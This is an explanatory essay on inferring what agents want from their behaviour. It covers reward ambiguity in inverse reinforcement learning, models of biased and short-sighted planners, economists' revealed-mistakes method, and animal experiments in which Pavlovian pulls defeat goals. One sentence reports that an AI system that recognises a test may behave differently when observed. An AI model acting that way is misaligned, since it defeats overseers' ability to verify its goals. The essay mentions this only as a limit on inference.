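Most formal work avoids the no-free-lunch result by fixing a planner in advance, sometimes one with particular human biases built in. Even then, the reward function is only *partially identifiable*, meaning that the behaviour rules out some reward functions but leaves more than one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for the planners that researchers use most.

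One of these planners is perfect. Another is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. It takes action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes a and acts as well as possible afterwards, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If the agent really is Boltzmann-rational, an observer with unlimited data can learn how it ranks all possible policies in its present environment. If the agent is perfect, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the rest compare, because a perfect agent's behaviour never shows which of two mistakes it considers worse.

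Some ambiguity remains in both cases. For example, we can give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each step of delay. After discounting, the amount added on entering a situation cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the change does not affect which actions are worth taking. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data from the same environment removes this ambiguity.

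The ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose students pass a hard course half the time. One reward function gives 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and another does the reverse. The course is worth 0.5 under both, so they lead to the same choices. If better teaching raises the pass rate to 90 per cent, the course is worth 0.9 to a student who wants to pass and 0.1 to one who wants to fail. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight change in what actions lead to can make such reward functions disagree. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour in the old environment can be as much as 1 apart in the new one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance.

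Watching the agent in both environments would help an observer who knows how the agent plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that, given this knowledge, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. If the planner is unknown, adding environments does not help, because the degenerate planner-reward pairs fit the behaviour in all of them.

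The agent's beliefs are also unknown. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people correctly judge the probable results of their actions, but the same work calls this a strong assumption. It does not hold for the student who thinks a double load is the fastest route to a degree. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that beliefs can leave an agent unpredictable even when it is competent and the observer knows what it is maximising. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use the system for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease agree on everything observed so far. Under one model, the first treatment would help 20 per cent of the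 new patients and the second would help 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from the system's past choices which model it has learned, so nobody can tell from them which treatment it will choose.

An agent may also behave differently because someone is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that proofs of identifiability typically assume that behaviour does not depend on how observers collect data, which is false for an AI system that can recognise a test.

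All these results concern an observer who has the right planner. Skalse and Abate also study what happens when the planner is slightly wrong, and find that the effect depends on the kind of error. For all the standard planners, a tiny mistake about the discount factor γ can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. These are worst cases, and the typical error may be much smaller. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice did lead to large errors, but better models reduced them.

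An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is a Boltzmann-rational planner will still learn which policies are best for the agent, provided that the agent takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best one most often. Occasional mistakes therefore don't mislead the observer, whatever their pattern. But the overworked student does the worse thing nearly every evening, and an observer who expects only occasional mistakes will take each further evening at his desk as more evidence that he likes to study when he is exhausted.

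## Which assumptions make the inference possible?

Behaviour alone is compatible with every goal, so observers can learn nothing from it without assuming something about how agents turn goals into actions. The usual assumption is that an agent mostly does what serves its goal but sometimes makes mistakes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another in this way, and compared the process with vision, in which the brain works backwards from a flat image to the objects that produced it. Similarly, someone who sees a woman stop, turn and run back down the street infers that she has changed her mind or finished an errand.

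### Mistakes as noise

The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the actions. The term on the left is the *posterior*, the goal's probability after seeing them. The middle term is how likely the actions would be if the agent had that goal, and it depends on what the observer assumes about the agent.

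The most common assumption is the *noisy-choice model*, or Boltzmann-rational planner, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). If β is 2 and one of two actions is better by 1, the agent takes it 88 per cent of the time. If it is better by 2, the agent takes it 98 per cent of the time, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses this rule, but its agents choose among plans that would be good if their beliefs were true.

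The model suits accidental slips, but it treats each mistake as independent of the last, so a repeated mistake quickly misleads the observer. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it nine times as likely that the overworked student prefers rest on a Sunday evening as that he prefers study. With a β of 2 and a difference in value of 1, the student has a 12 per cent chance of studying if he prefers rest and an 88 per cent chance if he prefers study. Each evening he studies therefore multiplies the odds that he prefers study by 7.4. After two such evenings the odds are six to one in favour, and after ten they are more than fifty million to one.

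A lower β does not solve this. Even a student who chose at random would rest on about half of the evenings, and would have only about a one in a thousand chance of studying ten evenings in a row. The model has no setting at which a person who prefers rest usually studies.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The paper allows for such cases by building two common sources of repeated error into the planner.

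One is false belief. The other is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44, so he prefers to wait the extra day for the $110. On day 30, he changes his mind and takes the $100.

Such a person's behaviour depends on whether he foresees this. Evans and colleagues imagine Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is *naive*, meaning she plans as if her later self will value things as she does now. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

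Alice's walk is a poor one whatever she wants. If she wanted doughnuts, another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have walked on. Under the model, this walk implies that she either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, an observer can infer from her failure that she values the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not so much more that she could resist them.

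Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgement in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw earlier walks in which the person went to the café, and then rated explanations for a walk like Alice's or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the second, 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than ignorance (perhaps Alice did not know that the nearer branch was open) or ordinary preference (perhaps she liked the other branch better). The model and the participants agreed on the three best explanations for each walk.

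The third experiment comes closest to the student's case. Fifty people saw someone choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so too. A model without hyperbolic discounting gave the doughnut shop the higher probability. The human result has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. It suggests that people don't simply count choices, but not that they can reliably identify a preference that most of the choices go against. Because the walkers were fictional, agreement between the model and the participants can't show that either was right.

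### Reading a goal from a failed plan

Some mistakes, such as walking to the bus stop without your keys, come from not thinking far enough ahead rather than from temptation. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that make this kind of mistake. Such an agent searches for a plan until it has used up a limited search budget, carries out the partial plan, and then searches again. The budget varies at random, and the search is imperfect.

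Their main test is a maze containing three coloured gems, some behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In some runs the agent uses its only key to open a door and get closer to a gem, then finds a second locked door and is stuck. It should have collected the other keys first.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed a run of this kind to 18 people. The participants named the red gem as soon as the agent opened the first door on the way to it, although they could see that the agent would never get there. At the same point, the noisy-choice model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow one, which the agent could still reach without a key. The model assumes that the agent has worked out the consequences of every move, and such an agent would almost never have wasted the key if it wanted the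 red gem. The blunder is strong evidence for the red gem only to an observer who expects blunders of this kind, because a short-sighted agent has little reason to open that door except to get the gem behind it.

In a pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people judged ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed. The short-sighted model's probabilities correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for noisy choice. Its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. A quarter of the way through a run in the maze, it ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases, and it did no better later. A noisy-choice method given the runs in advance did so in 44 per cent of cases at the same point, but in 80 per cent by the three-quarter mark. Without this help, noisy choice did no better than guessing, mainly because it could not finish calculating the value of every position, so part of the difference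 comes from computing time rather than psychology.

Alanqary and colleagues added two more kinds of mistake. An agent may carry out an action it did not intend, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. In a game where the agent spells words with lettered blocks, 27 people recognised "paer" as an attempt at "pear", while the noisy-choice model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86 in the two games. But the noisy-choice model also matched people well on the short-sighted plans in the spelling game, probably because the agent needed only a move or two to undo them. The size of a mistake is a clue to its kind. Someone who turns back one step from the front door probably made a slip, but if they got as far as the bus stop, they probably had a bad plan.

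Assuming that people pursue only goals they can reach would be unwise. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, gave 95 people puzzles that involved pushing a box to a target. Some puzzles had no solution, and participants made about 15 moves on average before giving up on those. When participants guessed which of two targets another player was aiming for, they favoured the reachable one, at 61 per cent, before seeing any moves. Once they had seen some, reachability made almost no difference to their guesses.

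### Fixing the goal and inferring the error

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) reverse the problem in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They assume that the observer knows what a driver wants and must infer what the driver tends to overlook. Their simulated drivers plan perfectly, but only around the objects they notice. A driver biased towards ignoring ice will cross an icy patch that a driver who noticed it would avoid.

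They then tried to explain such a driver without the bias, by assuming that he noticed everything and enjoyed driving on ice. Even with the best-fitting ice bonus and noise level, and an adjustable discount rate, the simulated driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes missed the destination. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original had crossed about equally often. A different goal therefore doesn't always explain behaviour as well as a mistake does, at least if the observer allows only simple goals and a planner that is perfect apart from noise. Banerjee and colleagues tried only a few kinds of bonus, and a reward function tailored to every movement would have done better.

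Some biases were hard to infer in the experiments because they had little effect on behaviour. With 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not biases about parked cars. The drivers had such strong reason to avoid hitting parked cars that they usually paid attention to them whatever their bias. The method also worked in simulated versions of real traffic scenes, using about twelve minutes of driving, but nobody has yet tested it on human drivers.

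### Recovering preferences from mistaken bets

All these methods start from a list of possible errors. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin show how an observer can discover an error from a person's choices and then use it to learn what the person wants.

Suppose a woman sees a fair coin come up heads three times. She can then choose between a bet that pays $120 if the next flip is heads and $90 if it is tails, and one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. The first bet is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50, but she takes the second. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she has seen no flips she chooses the better bet. If we assume only that she values money equally after heads and after tails, she must believe that the side that has not come up lately is more likely to come up next, which is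 the gambler's fallacy.

Now suppose she is offered two bets with fruit as prizes. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives her five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. An observer who assumes she knows that heads and tails are still equally likely would think she is giving up a piece of fruit for nothing. But if she expects tails, she is giving it up for a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. Kőszegi and Rabin describe her preferences as revealed by her behaviour, "even though they are not implemented by behavior."

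Kőszegi and Rabin accept that no pattern of choices can disprove that she simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, and that economists who assume perfect rationality also rely on assumptions that choices cannot test. They prefer to explain her bets by the fallacy because it also explains what she does with fruit and predicts her other bets, whereas a taste for betting on tails would need a further assumption for each new case.

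*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), a longer treatment by the same two economists, applies the method to small investors who trade so often that fees take much of their returns. They may enjoy trading, or they may overestimate how well they pick shares. An observer could offer them bets on whether the shares they have just bought will outperform others. If they take such bets at bad odds, they probably trade because they expect to profit. A tutor could use the same method with the overworked student by offering him, before term starts, a small private bet on whether students with a double load learn more than students with a normal one.

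Evidence that someone has made a mistake does not always show which of their choices to respect. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for one during labour. Perhaps she predicted wrongly because she could not imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have judged the pain correctly but been unable to keep to a decision she still endorses, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. Further evidence is needed to tell which explanation is right.

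### The student hears about rest

A small calculation shows what kind of further evidence helps. A student can take a normal course load or an overload, and an observer considers three explanations for his choice. He may want to learn and have true beliefs about how to do it (prior probability 0.5), want to look hardworking (0.25), or want to learn but believe that more hours always mean more learning (0.25).

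A well-informed learner favours the normal load, while the other two kinds of student favour the overload. Under each explanation, the action the student favours has a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. With a β of 2, he takes the favoured action with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the other with probability 0.12.

He takes the overload. The observer multiplies each prior by the chance of that choice, which gives 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the well-informed learner and 0.25 × 0.88 = 0.22 for each of the others. These add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives posteriors of 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44.

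A tutor then shows him good evidence that rest improves learning. This gives him no reason to change if he wants to look hardworking, but if he wanted to learn and was wrong about hours, he now favours a normal load, as the well-informed learner already did. The observer multiplies again, starting from the new probabilities.

| Explanation | Before | After he takes the overload | If he then persists | If he then switches |
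|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn, true beliefs | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Wants to look hardworking | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Wants to learn, thinks hours equal learning | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The overload is evidence against the student being a well-informed learner, but it does not distinguish a different goal from a poor strategy, because both predict it equally well. The burnout that follows does not distinguish them either, since a double load exhausts a student whether he took it on to impress people or to learn. His response to correction helps distinguish them. If he persists, the odds are more than seven to one that he wants to look hardworking rather than that he has a false belief about hours. If he switches, the odds are more than seven to one in favour of the false belief.

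### Changing the circumstances

Correction is an example of a more general test. A claim about what people really want should predict what they would do in substantially different circumstances, such as if they had different information or expected other people to behave differently. Otherwise it only redescribes what they already do. Experimenters run a version of this test on animals by making a reward unpleasant and seeing whether the animals keep working for it.

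A tutor could test why the student takes extra courses by making sure nobody can find out how many he takes. A student who wants to look hardworking should then lose interest in the extra courses, while one who thinks that hours equal learning should keep them. The tutor could also offer an easy course with a reputation for being hard. The student who wants to look hardworking should take it, while the one who wants to learn should ask what it teaches. Each prediction depends on a model of the whole person, including what he knows and how well he plans, so an error in any part of that model could make the prediction wrong.

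The changes should also be small enough to try. Nobody can observe what the student would want if he knew everything and reasoned perfectly. Those wants may matter for ethics, but they would not predict what he does after one conversation with his tutor.

Researchers have begun to choose the circumstances systematically. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the choice as a problem of experimental design, in which the observer looks for the environments that best reveal the limits on an agent's planning. The tutor would learn very little from watching the student enrol for another double load, because both remaining explanations predict it.

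### When correction fails

The calculation assumes that the student takes in what the tutor tells him. He may agree with the advice while the part of him that feels guilty about resting carries on as before. If the advice has only an even chance of reaching the part of him that decides how many courses to take, a student with the false belief would persist half the time. Persisting would then give the wish to look hardworking a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.85, and the false belief 0.35 instead of 0.12, while the remaining explanation would have 0.02 instead of 0.03. If the advice never reaches that part, the wish to look hardworking and the false belief remain equally probable whatever he does.

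A bet can help here too. If the student now bets that a normal load is better for learning but still enrols for a double one, he has at least understood the tutor. A simple false belief is then a less likely explanation for his enrolment, but still a possible one, because the part of him that places the bet may not be the part that fills in the enrolment form.

The inference also assumes that the true explanation is on the list. If the student overworks because he dreads disappointing his parents, the calculation will still divide all the probability among three wrong answers. The experiments with gems and words also used short lists, with three goals in one and five in the other. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents each possible goal as a small computer program, which allows for goals that nobody listed in advance. It was designed for robots that learn tasks from demonstrations,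 where a goal is something like an arrangement of objects.

Finally, the more incompetence an observer allows for, the weaker the evidence any behaviour provides about the agent's goals. With a β of 0.5 instead of 2, the student takes the action he favours only 62 per cent of the time. If he takes the overload and persists after the tutor's advice, the probabilities are 0.31, 0.43 and 0.26, not very far from where they started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested their method on runs from agents that judged much more crudely how close they were to finishing a word. The share of correct guesses three-quarters of the way through fell from 87 to 43 per cent.

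An observer can reduce this problem by attributing to people only errors that also show up elsewhere in their behaviour. If the student advises a friend to skip sleep before an exam the friend badly needs to pass, he probably believes that more hours mean more learning. If he tells the friend to rest, that explanation of his own double load is much harder to defend.

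## Can a motivational system be bad at getting what it is for?

How much incompetence an observer should allow for depends on how badly real agents pursue their goals. Experiments with hungry animals are a good way to test this, because a hungry chick clearly wants food. If it keeps doing something that loses it the food, its strategy must be at fault.

### A food cup that runs away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 chicks in a straight alley containing a cup of food. The chicks were a few days old, had gone without food overnight and had already learned to eat from the cup. Photocells tracked each chick as it walked, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. A chick that walked 10 centimetres towards the cup ended up 10 centimetres further from it, and could reach it only by walking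 away and letting it catch up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it but had to walk further than usual.

Each chick had ten attempts a day for ten days, with a minute for each attempt. For half the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the other half, the chick's whole visible surroundings moved with the cup.

| What moved | Success when the cup moved half as far as the chick | Success when it moved twice as far |
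|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| The cup and the surroundings | 94% | 22% |

Some of the chicks that failed ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger switched off the motor and gave every chick ten more attempts with a stationary cup. All the groups succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time, so the chicks still wanted the food and were able to walk to it.

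Practice did not reliably help. When only the cup moved, the chicks first learned to walk to a spot Hershberger had marked with shiny tape, where they would meet the cup. Then they began to turn towards the cup too early, which sent it away again. By the ninth day they were doing worse than the chicks whose surroundings also moved.

One chick found a way round the problem. It faced the side wall, stretched its neck so that it looked above the cup and not at the food, and sidestepped until the tape over the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 attempts. But if it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the others.

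### Pecking away a meal

If a small light comes on for a few seconds before grain arrives, a pigeon soon starts to peck the light, although the grain would come anyway. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes an experiment in which pecking the light lost the bird its food (Williams and Williams, 1969). The light came on for six seconds, and grain followed only if the bird had not pecked it. Ten birds had this rule from the start, so pecking the light never earned them food. All ten began to peck, and nine continued. Other birds had earned grain by pecking before the rule changed. They pecked slightly less afterwards, but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

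Each peck also turned the light off. Grain usually arrived when the light went off, so the birds might have found this change rewarding in itself. Schwartz removed this possible reward in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials.

The birds were also sensitive to consequences. Williams and Williams added a second light that came on and went off with the first, but pecking it lost the birds nothing. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to this harmless light. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two lights without any signal, the birds soon switched to the newly harmless one. Learning which light to peck was much easier for them than learning not to peck.

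Later work found a weaker effect. In *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), Sanabria and colleagues report that the rule greatly reduced pecking, and they estimate that it would eventually have fallen close to the rate of birds with no reason to peck. Their procedure was slightly different, because the light stayed on for a fixed time whatever the bird did. Pigeons can therefore learn to hold back, and some learn quickly, but under some conditions others lose a large share of their food for a very long time.

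### The pig and the piggy bank

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for advertisements, fairs and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reviews 14 years of their work with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and describes failures that their training in psychology had not prepared them for.

A pig learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, earning food after every four or five. At first it ran back and forth eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. The same thing happened with one pig after another. A raccoon that had learned to put a single coin in a box could not manage two, because it spent seconds or even minutes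 rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. About a fifth of the chickens that were supposed to peck a plastic capsule off a slide dragged it into the cage instead and hammered it on the floor.

All these movements are part of how each species gets food in the wild. Pigs root, chickens break open seed pods, and raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may remove the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands called the change "instinctive drift".

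These are trainers' stories without control groups, and the Brelands chose them from a larger number. But they include one informative test. The Brelands first suspected that the pig was dawdling because it was not hungry enough, so they made it hungrier, and the rooting got worse. If the pig had been rooting because it had lost interest in the food, more hunger should have reduced the rooting. Hunger seems to have strengthened both the wish for food and the useless behaviour.

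### Learning what predicts food and learning what produces it

Psychologists usually explain such cases with two kinds of learning. *Pavlovian learning* is learning that one thing predicts another, as a dog learns that a bell comes before meat. These predictions trigger ready-made responses, so an animal approaches and handles whatever predicts food and freezes or backs away from whatever predicts harm. *Instrumental learning* is learning what an action achieves, such as that pressing a lever delivers a food pellet.

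In the wild, an animal that approaches signs of food usually gets more food. Pigeons even learn to peck a light faster when it merely predicts grain than when they have to peck it to get the grain. The experiments above deliberately separate approaching signs of food from getting it. Whenever a pigeon doesn't peck, grain follows the light, so the light keeps predicting grain and attracting pecks.

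Hershberger thought instead that an animal selects something to see, such as the cup getting larger, and that its muscles then automatically reduce the difference between that and what it sees. In the reversed alley, each correction increases the difference. This explanation fits the sidestepping chick well, since that chick failed whenever it looked at the cup. Watson, de Wit and colleagues (2012), in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, class the chicks' running as Pavlovian approach, because chicks sensitive to the results of their running should have learned to turn round. On either account, the chicks' behaviour was directed at the food but could not adapt to the reversed alley.

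### Adding up two pulls

In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) built a small mathematical model of the conflict. A simulated pigeon chooses on each trial between pecking the light, which earns 0, and holding back, which earns 1.

The instrumental system keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings, q(peck) and q(hold). After each trial, it moves the estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards the reward that followed. With enough experience, q(hold) approaches 1 and q(peck) approaches 0, which are the correct values. The Pavlovian system keeps one number, v, for the average amount of food that follows the light, without distinguishing between pecking and holding back. If the bird holds back on 40 per cent of trials, v ends up at about 0.4.

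Only pecking benefits from the Pavlovian pull, because pecking is what pigeons do to signs of food. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets how much that pull counts, and the instrumental estimates count for the remaining 1 − ω. The probability of holding back is

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ[(1 − ω)(q(hold) − q(peck)) − ωv]))

where a larger μ means that the bird follows the stronger pull more consistently. Once the estimates have settled, q(hold) − q(peck) is 1 and v equals P(hold), so we can solve the equation for any weight. With μ at 5 it gives these results.

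| Weight on the Pavlovian pull (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and eats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 1 | 24% |

A bird with a weight of 0.8 loses more than 60 per cent of its food, although its instrumental system has learned that pecking earns nothing. More information about pecking would not help it. Even at a weight of 1, the bird still gets some food, because it stops pecking at a light that is rarely followed by food.

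Dayan and colleagues think the same conflict could explain some human lapses, such as a dieter eating a cream bun. People often explain these lapses by hyperbolic discounting, as with Alice at the doughnut shop. In a second simulation, an agent is crossing a grid towards food when a light it associates with food comes on elsewhere. When the Pavlovian pull has a moderate weight, the light captures the agent from some starting points but not others. The captured agent looks impatient because it is drawn to something nearby that predicts reward, though it values future rewards no less than before. If this is what happens to Alice, the sight and smell of the shop should matter more than how soon she could be eating.

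### One choice, step by step

In *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) keep the weighted sum but expand what the systems do. They first developed their model for rats, some of which approach a signal for food while others go straight to where the food will arrive.

The instrumental system builds a map of what leads to what and uses it to predict the results of each action. It scores each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. Suppose holding back leads to food worth 0.8, after a deduction for the wait, and pecking leads to nothing. Holding back then scores 0 and pecking scores −0.8.

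The Pavlovian system attaches a value to each object, such as the light or the food tray, without looking ahead. It raises an object's value when things turn out better than that value and lowers it when they turn out worse. For example, if the light has a value of 0.5, an outcome better than 0.5 raises it.

The model then adds the two, with weights 1 − ω and ω. The value of the light adds a bonus to pecking but not to holding back, because holding back is not directed at anything. The noisy-choice rule turns the totals into probabilities. The two birds in the table differ only in ω.

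| Weight (ω) | Total for holding back | Total for pecking | Chance of pecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.54 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 × (−0.8) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.37 | 92% |

The chance of pecking falls from 92 per cent because no food follows a peck, so each peck lowers the value of the light. Once that value drops below about 0.09, the bird is more likely to hold back than to peck. When it holds back, the food arrives, the light regains its value, and the pecking returns. Lesaint and colleagues found this kind of irregular alternation in their simulations. Birds with a high weight lost almost half of the 50 rewards available in a session and did not improve, while birds with a low weight stopped pecking after a few tries.

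The model also explains why the bird pecks the harmless second light. The instrumental system does not favour walking up to either light, since food can follow either choice. But food always follows the harmless light and only sometimes follows the one that loses the bird food when pecked, so the harmless light acquires the higher value and the bird pecks it. The bird loses no food this way, and its urge to peck is as strong as before.

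Lesaint and colleagues suggest that most of the pigeons in the 1969 experiment had a high weight and most of Sanabria's had a low one. They count one bird from the earlier experiment, which collected more than 90 per cent of its food, in the low-weight group. Their explanation is possible, but they set the model's parameters by hand to match the general shape of the results, and they used the same simulated task for both experiments although the real procedures differed. To find out whether the birds or the procedures made the difference, someone would have to measure each bird's weight in a different task and use it to predict which birds will peck.

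### When the reward loses its value

While the pigeons' rule changed what an action achieved, a companion test called *outcome devaluation* changes how much the animal wants the result. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for a certain food, lets it eat its fill of that food, and then gives it the lever again. No food arrives during this last stage, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the lever. If it immediately presses less, the pressing was *goal-directed*, meaning that it depended on how much the rat currently wanted the food. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit, and the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it. Watson and colleagues explain that long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits.

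One could test the overworked student in the same way, by seeing whether he still sits down to study on Sunday after deciding to leave university. If he does, his studying no longer depends on wanting the degree.

Results from smokers suggest that both kinds of control can operate in one person at the same time. Watson and colleagues describe two studies in which smokers worked for cigarettes, one by Lee Hogarth and a co-author and the other by Hogarth alone. Health warnings in one study and nicotine replacement in the other made them work less, as expected if they were pursuing something they now wanted less. But a picture or other cue associated with smoking made them work harder again, and the boost was no smaller after the warnings or the nicotine. The cue evidently reminded them of cigarettes without reminding them that they now wanted cigarettes less.

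### Pressing a button for a robot

People also find it hard to hold back when doing so earns a reward. In *Adolescents exhibit reduced Pavlovian biases on instrumental learning* (Raab and Hartley, 2020), 61 people aged 8 to 25 played a game with four coloured robots. Two robots could give the player a ticket and two could take one away. In each pair, the player had to press a button for one robot and not for the other, and learn which was which by trial and error. The right response brought the better result 80 per cent of the time, and the wrong response 20 per cent.

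Players of every age did best with the robot that gave tickets for pressing, although all four robots would have been equally easy if people learned only what their actions achieved. Children were biased towards pressing for robots that gave tickets and towards doing nothing for robots that took them. Adults showed this bias less strongly, and teenagers less still. Each group had only about 20 people, and the evidence for the teenage dip was weak in one of the measures, so the bias is a safer finding than the dip.

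Raab and Hartley fitted a model much like the pigeon's, in which the score for pressing gets a bonus of π times the robot's average payoff, plus a small general bonus for pressing anything. Their typical values allow a rough comparison. Take the robot that rewards *not* pressing, and suppose the player has pressed half the time so far. For a typical child, not pressing is better by about 1.9 points on the model's scale, but the bonuses for pressing come to about 2.7. For a typical adult, the figures are 2.7 and 1.2. The child's bonuses outweigh what the child has learned and the adult's do not, although the adult still feels some of the pull. (The values are medians, and no actual child need have all of them.)

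Larger rewards can make the problem worse, as greater hunger did for the pigs. *Reframing dopamine* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2023) discusses an experiment in which rats had to keep their noses in a hole for nearly two seconds to earn a reward. When they instead had to leave the hole and press a lever, they did so reliably for a large reward, but they were worse at staying put for one.

### Freezing when it is time to act

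Threats produce the opposite error. In another experiment that Lloyd and Dayan discuss, rats had ten seconds after a tone to press a lever and avoid a shock. About half of them often failed to press in time, and these rats also froze more. Freezing is a good response to a predator that has not noticed the animal, but a rat cannot press a lever while frozen.

Freezing can make the rat more likely to freeze again, because each time it freezes it gets a shock, which makes the tone more frightening. Pecking has the opposite effect on the pigeon, which loses food each time it pecks and so finds the light a little less attractive.

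Threat can improve or impair performance on the same task. In *Aversive Pavlovian Responses Affect Human Instrumental Motor Performance*, Rigoli, Pavone and Pezzulo (2012) asked 38 volunteers to press a button while a moving ball was inside a circle. On half of the trials, the colour of the circle warned them that a mistake would bring an electric shock. When the ball was slow, the threat raised their success rate, for example from 54 to 61 per cent in the second block of trials. When the ball was fast, the threat lowered it from 39 to 34 per cent. The volunteers had the same reason to avoid a shock at both speeds, and more reason to succeed than when no shock was threatened. The extra motivation seems to have improved their performance when they had time to use it and disrupted it when they did not.

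### Checking the stove

The laboratory tasks last minutes, and an experimenter built the trap, but some everyday habits have a similar structure that nobody designed. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may go back to the kitchen ten times to make sure the gas is off. The apparent goal is to be safe and to feel certain of it. In Lopatka and Rachman's experiment, *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking* (1995), people who checked compulsively felt less urge to check when someone else took over responsibility for anything that might go wrong. This supports the idea that they were seeking safety and certainty, because someone who merely enjoyed checking, or did it by rote, would have had no reason to change.

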